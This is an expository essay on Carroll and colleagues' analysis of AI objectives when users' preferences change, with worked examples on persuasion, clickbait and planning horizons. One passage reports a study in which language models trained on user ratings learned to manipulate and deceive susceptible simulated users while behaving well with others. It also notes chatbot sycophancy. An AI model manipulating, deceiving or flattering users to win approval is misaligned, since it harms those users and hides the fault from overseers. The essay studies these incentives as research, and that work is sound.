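An assistant with the initial objective can have a reason to change its user, even though it gets no credit for satisfying new preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could get him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it.

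Suppose Derek values a day as a poet at 10 while he is ambitious, but at −10 once he is a poet, and always values any other day at 0. If the assistant encourages him one day, he is a poet the next. If it stops, he gives up writing and his ambition returns. If it encourages him every day for eleven days, he spends ten of them as a poet. Those days total 100 by his initial scores, so the assistant encourages him every day, even though they total −100 by the scores he holds on the days themselves.

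The assistant has removed the ambition it was serving, because living the life Derek wanted makes him dislike it. The initial objective also puts no limit on the harm, since it would be the same even if he scored his days as a poet at −1,000.

An assistant with the final objective encourages Derek for ten days and stops on the eleventh, so that his ambition returns in time for him to look back with approval on ten days that he hated.

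The privileged objective picks one cognitive state as the right one and uses its scores throughout. Examples include removing a user's present bias and Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which means giving people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. Choosing the state is a moral judgement, and the objective doesn't stop the system from changing the user. If the designer decides that Derek's ambition is what he really wants, the assistant will still make him a poet who dislikes poetry.

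### Trying not to influence anyone

The natural-shift objective scores each step by the preferences the user would have had at that step without the system. A reading app with this objective could move from picture books to novels as a child grows up, while one with the initial objective would stay with picture books. But Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant would still make him a poet. The objective also gives no credit for improvements the user would not have reached alone. If Charlie would never have questioned his unhealthy thoughts by himself, the objective gives the chatbot no reason to help him question them.

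The constrained real-time objective adds up the user's reactions as they occur, but allows only policies under which the user's preferences develop as they would have anyway. The system therefore can't influence the preferences of Bob or Derek. In most of the examples, the only optimal policy is to do nothing, and a tutor or therapist with this objective could hardly do its job.

A myopic system considers only the current step, so it can't sacrifice Bob's reaction today for his approval tomorrow. It can still influence people by accident. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site scores a clickbait story at 5 and a proper news story at 4. One clickbait story permanently disillusions her, after which she scores news at 1 and clickbait at 0. A myopic recommender shows her clickbait first, then news. Over five stories, the total score is 5 + 4 × 1 = 9, while five news stories would have scored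 20.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reward function the user could come to have ranks it at least as high as doing nothing:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(t)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(t)\Big]\qquad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

Among these policies, the system picks one that is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other policy scores higher on one reward function without scoring lower on another. Their example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor ended up in, but every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is worst. The system can therefore encourage either career without comparing one version's scores with another's.

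The objective doesn't specify which career to encourage, so a system could follow it perfectly and still push every undecided user towards whichever job its owner was recruiting for. When the versions of a person disagree more than Taylor's do, the objective usually permits no intervention, so the system leaves Bob and Derek alone and never nudges Diana to exercise.

### How far ahead the system plans

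These failures depend partly on the horizon. To compare horizons, Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive precisely. An objective creates one if

$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi^*)\neq P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_0)\qquad\text{for every best policy }\pi^*$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if a system cannot maximize it without changing how the user's preferences develop. The definition doesn't require the system to aim at that change. For example, a system rewarded only for acting at random would have an influence incentive if its random actions altered what people want.

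Lengthening the horizon has three effects. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system that plans only five steps ahead can't discover a ten-step method of persuasion. It gives the system more time to make up for what it loses by influencing someone, as with Bob. It also includes delayed harms in the calculation, as with the clickbait, which looks best over one step but not over five.

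All three can apply to the same influence. In one worked example, a system earns 1 per step if it leaves the user alone. If it influences him, it loses 10 on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Steps | Leave him alone | Influence him |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

With a horizon of one step, the system can't change the user's preferences. With two to five steps, it can but has no incentive to. It has an incentive with six to fifteen steps, but not with sixteen or more. A designer who shortened the horizon from twenty steps to ten to make this system safer would give it an incentive to change the user's preferences.

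A theorem gives a more definite answer when influence keeps increasing the reward. It covers the real-time objective when the user has two possible reward functions, each action has a certain result, and the user can't change back once the system has influenced him. Let $\bar r_1$ be the highest average reward per step that the system can sustain without influencing him, and $\bar r_2$ an average it can sustain afterwards. If $\bar r_2$ is greater than $\bar r_1$, then with a long enough horizon every best policy influences him. Influencing him takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost along the way is limited, while the gain of $\bar r_2-\bar r_1$ accumulates at every later step and must eventually exceed that loss.

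The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies to him. The theorem also applies to both harmful and welcome influence. For example, a French tutor whose pupil comes to love the language would satisfy its conditions.

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to discourage clickbait. They point out that a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to make viewing addictive, so lengthening the horizon may replace one bad incentive with another.

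A system that makes one choice at a time can in effect learn to plan ahead, though its designer may think it is myopic. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting which one will lead to the longest viewing session. It learns to predict from past sessions, whose length depended on the later videos it chose. When engineers retrain it on new sessions, its predictions reflect its improved later choices, and the next retraining improves those choices further. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the policy that is best over the whole session. The system then plans, in effect, as far ahead as its predictions extend. In practice, prediction errors and changing audiences would weaken the effect.

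### What current training methods resemble

Designers rarely choose among these objectives deliberately. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training methods already resemble some of them, depending on when people give feedback:

- Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement resemble the real-time objective, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Most recommenders in use when the paper appeared were closer to the myopic one.
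- A chatbot trained on long simulated conversations, with a reward function learned from the user beforehand, resembles the initial objective.
- The usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished replies, resembles the final objective if each word counts as a step, since people judge a reply after it has had its effect on them. If each reply counts as one step, the same training resembles the myopic objective.

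The comparison is loose, as the two descriptions of chatbot training show. It also makes three simplifying assumptions: that the record of past events reveals the user's cognitive state, that everyone's cognitive states change by the same rules, and that the training data cover the states later users will be in. If these assumptions fail, the system learns a mixture of scores from many people in many cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues liken this to a privileged objective based on a cognitive state that nobody is ever in, and they see no reason to expect such a mixture to strike the right balance between a person's different selves.

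The people who rate a chatbot's replies during training are often not its users. Training then rewards the chatbot for winning over the raters, and the methods that achieve this may or may not change its users' preferences.

Carroll and colleagues say that chatbot sycophancy is consistent with their analysis. But a chatbot can learn to flatter people because they already like flattery, so GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025 doesn't show that the model changed what anyone wanted.

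In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive these users when that improved the ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest, which would make the problem hard to notice in average results. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how much real people's preferences would change.

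Designers may also want to influence the answers people give. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is about getting people's stated preferences to fit the formula that a training method assumes. Under one such formula, people compare two clips of behaviour by the total reward in each, and under another, by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. Changing how someone compares two clips needn't change how much she values what happens in them. Researchers who record only her comparisons could mistake one change for the other.

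### Whether every objective really fails

The table below shows what each objective recommends in three of the examples, using the numbers above. Bob starts as a non-believer, Derek as ambitious and the reader as trusting. The table leaves out the privileged objective, whose recommendation depends on the choice of θ*.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | make him a believer | leave him alone | news, then clickbait at the very end |
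| Final | make him a believer | make him a poet until the last day | news |
| Initial | leave him alone | make him a poet | clickbait |
| Natural-shift | leave him alone | make him a poet | clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | leave him alone | leave him alone | news |
| Myopic | leave him alone | no preference | clickbait, then news |
| Pareto-efficient | leave him alone | leave him alone | news |

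The constrained and Pareto-efficient objectives give sensible results in all three columns. The complaint against them is that a system following them does too little, which matters more for some products than for others. A company that runs a news feed might gladly accept a rule against changing its readers' tastes, but the same rule would be useless for an exercise coach.

Their good results also depend on what counts as doing nothing, which is hard to define for a feed because any order of stories may affect the reader. Carroll and colleagues treat showing news stories as inaction because they expect a recommender based on upvotes to show those by default, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If the site's existing feed is all clickbait and the designer takes that as the baseline, both objectives protect the clickbait they seemed to rule out. The trusting reader scores news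 at 4 and clickbait at 5, so she ranks a switch to news below the baseline, and the Pareto-efficient objective keeps the clickbait. The constrained objective requires her preferences to develop as they would have under the baseline, so the system must disillusion her on the same schedule.

Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content have the same difficulty. They have compared algorithmic feeds with chronological feeds, random recommendations, other algorithms and having no platform. Each comparison could give a different answer about how much an algorithm influences people.

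The examples and their numbers are invented, so they prove that an objective can fail, but not that it often will. Carroll and colleagues also decided which outcomes were desirable, and they say that readers may disagree. A designer who knows the typical problems in one field could reasonably choose an objective that fails only in cases that don't arise there.

Finding an objective is harder for a system that deals with every part of someone's life. A feed can affect its user's politics, hobbies and travel plans, and she may welcome influence over some of these and resent it over others. No formula based only on scores can distinguish Bob's feed from Diana's trainer. A designer could record more about each case, such as whether the system changed the person's mind with false claims. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on leaving such facts out, but doubt that anyone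 could collect all the relevant ones.

The definition of normative ambiguity also gives equal standing to every cognitive state the person could reach. The scores Bob would give as a believer count as much as his scores beforehand, even though he becomes a believer only if the system makes him one. Someone who thinks manipulated preferences have no authority would ignore the believer's scores, and then Bob's case isn't ambiguous.

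Equal standing is especially awkward for the Pareto-efficient objective, because a more persuasive system can lead its users into more cognitive states, and each of those states has a veto. If a therapy chatbot could make Charlie hate therapy, it would have to satisfy the preferences he would have then, even though nobody intends to change him that way. A sufficiently persuasive chatbot might face so many vetoes that it had to do nothing.

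Philosophers have suggested narrower tests. L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges herself better off. Bob's feed would pass, because the believer is glad of it. Richard Pettigrew replied that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after. His test blocks Bob's feed without giving a veto to selves who never exist, but it also blocks Diana's trainer, because she objects to the first nudge when she is tired.

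The examples make it very doubtful that a designer can find an acceptable objective without deciding which changes in a person are legitimate, though they don't establish that every objective is unacceptable. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that a system could still behave acceptably, since people manage without a general theory when they help friends whose preferences change.

### Fixed targets and targets that follow the user

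The instruction "do what the user wants" can refer either to what the user wanted when the designer trained the system or to whatever she wants when the system acts. If she later comes to care about animal welfare, a system with a fixed target will keep recommending leather shoes, while one that follows her current preferences will change its recommendations.

One reason for a system to follow its user's changing tastes is that people often learn and improve, and a widely used system built on today's values could make that harder. Following the user also makes the system easier for her to correct, since a new wish is enough to change its behaviour. A system with a fixed target, however, needs less information about her. To follow her wishes closely, a system has to keep watching her, and someone who gained access to that information, or who could fake her wishes, could do a lot of harm. A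 system that follows her also has to decide which of her current wishes to follow, which present bias makes difficult even when her tastes are stable.

Either kind of system can have a reason to interfere with her. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a cooking video game in which a robot helps a human player. Each soup needs three onion deliveries and one plate delivery, and the player comes to enjoy whichever job he does more. Suppose he starts out enjoying only plates. A robot that maximises his enjoyment as it occurs would block the plates until he takes up onions, because once he likes onions he will enjoy three deliveries per soup instead of one. A robot that maximises enjoyment as judged by his original taste would keep him away from the onions, even when delivering one would improve the score, in case he came to like the job.

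A system can follow a user's changing preferences without being rewarded for changing them. At every step, it plans as though her present preferences will last, and it takes account of any change only when it plans again. Under this rule, the recommender doesn't try to make Bob believe conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them, it keeps showing them to him.

The rule works less well for Derek. When he is ambitious, the assistant encourages him to become a poet. When he is a poet, he dislikes it and the assistant stops. His ambition then returns, and the assistant starts again. The assistant treats each of his present wishes as permanent, so it keeps him switching between two lives without considering whether he would want that.

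### Judging the course of a change

A designer could instead let preferences change but regulate how they do, for example by replacing the ban on influence with a penalty. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and other colleagues used simulated users to develop a method that predicts how recommendations will shift a person's preferences and penalizes shifts that stray too far from a safe baseline. In Bob's case, a penalty of 90 for each step he spends as a believer would be enough to make the system leave him alone at any horizon. But the same penalty would stop Diana's trainer, and a cooking assistant with a similar penalty might never introduce its user to a dish she would come to love.

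Kanwal and Tran want the designer to consider the quality of the change as well as its size. They describe a person's preferences as layers that coexist and can conflict. For the woman ordering lunch, these might be a craving for fries, a goal of lowering her cholesterol, a view of herself as someone who keeps her resolutions, and a general concern for health and security. Each layer changes over time, and an AI system's design and actions affect how it changes. They treat alignment as a control problem in which the system should keep the whole trajectory of preferences within acceptable limits. They want a person's values to remain coherent, rest on sound beliefs, and be ones she endorses on reflection. They also want limits that protect those values from manipulation, and a process that leaves her more capable when the future is uncertain.

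These standards depend on facts that the scores leave out. If the conspiracy theories are false, Bob's new preferences rest on false beliefs, so the system should not produce those preferences. Diana's new enthusiasm for exercise doesn't depend on any false belief, so her trainer could go ahead with its nudges if she endorses them on reflection.

Derek's case is still unclear. He may know that poetry won't make him happy and want to write it anyway, so his ambition could satisfy all the standards before he starts. Once he is a poet, he might reflect just as carefully and reject that ambition. The standard of reflective endorsement then gives opposite answers before and after he becomes a poet, and someone still has to decide which answer to use.

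Checking for endorsement is also difficult. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when a doctor describes its results as survival rates rather than death rates. A system that asks a user whether she is happy with how her tastes have changed can influence her answer by how it words the question. If its objective rewards her approval, it has an incentive to learn which wording makes her more likely to say yes.

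Another question is who should set the limits. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns shape people's preferences on purpose, and that many people consider this legitimate. But a company that sets limits on how its users' values may develop has a commercial interest in the result, and a user may never find out what the limits are.

Formalizing these standards would require a richer model than the one behind the eight objectives. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting each reward function score changes from one reward function to another, as well as what happens at each step. Diana could then give a high score to becoming energetic after a nudge, and Bob could give a very low score to becoming a believer because of his feed, so the model could distinguish their cases. But once Bob had become a believer, he would also score that change, and he may be glad it happened.
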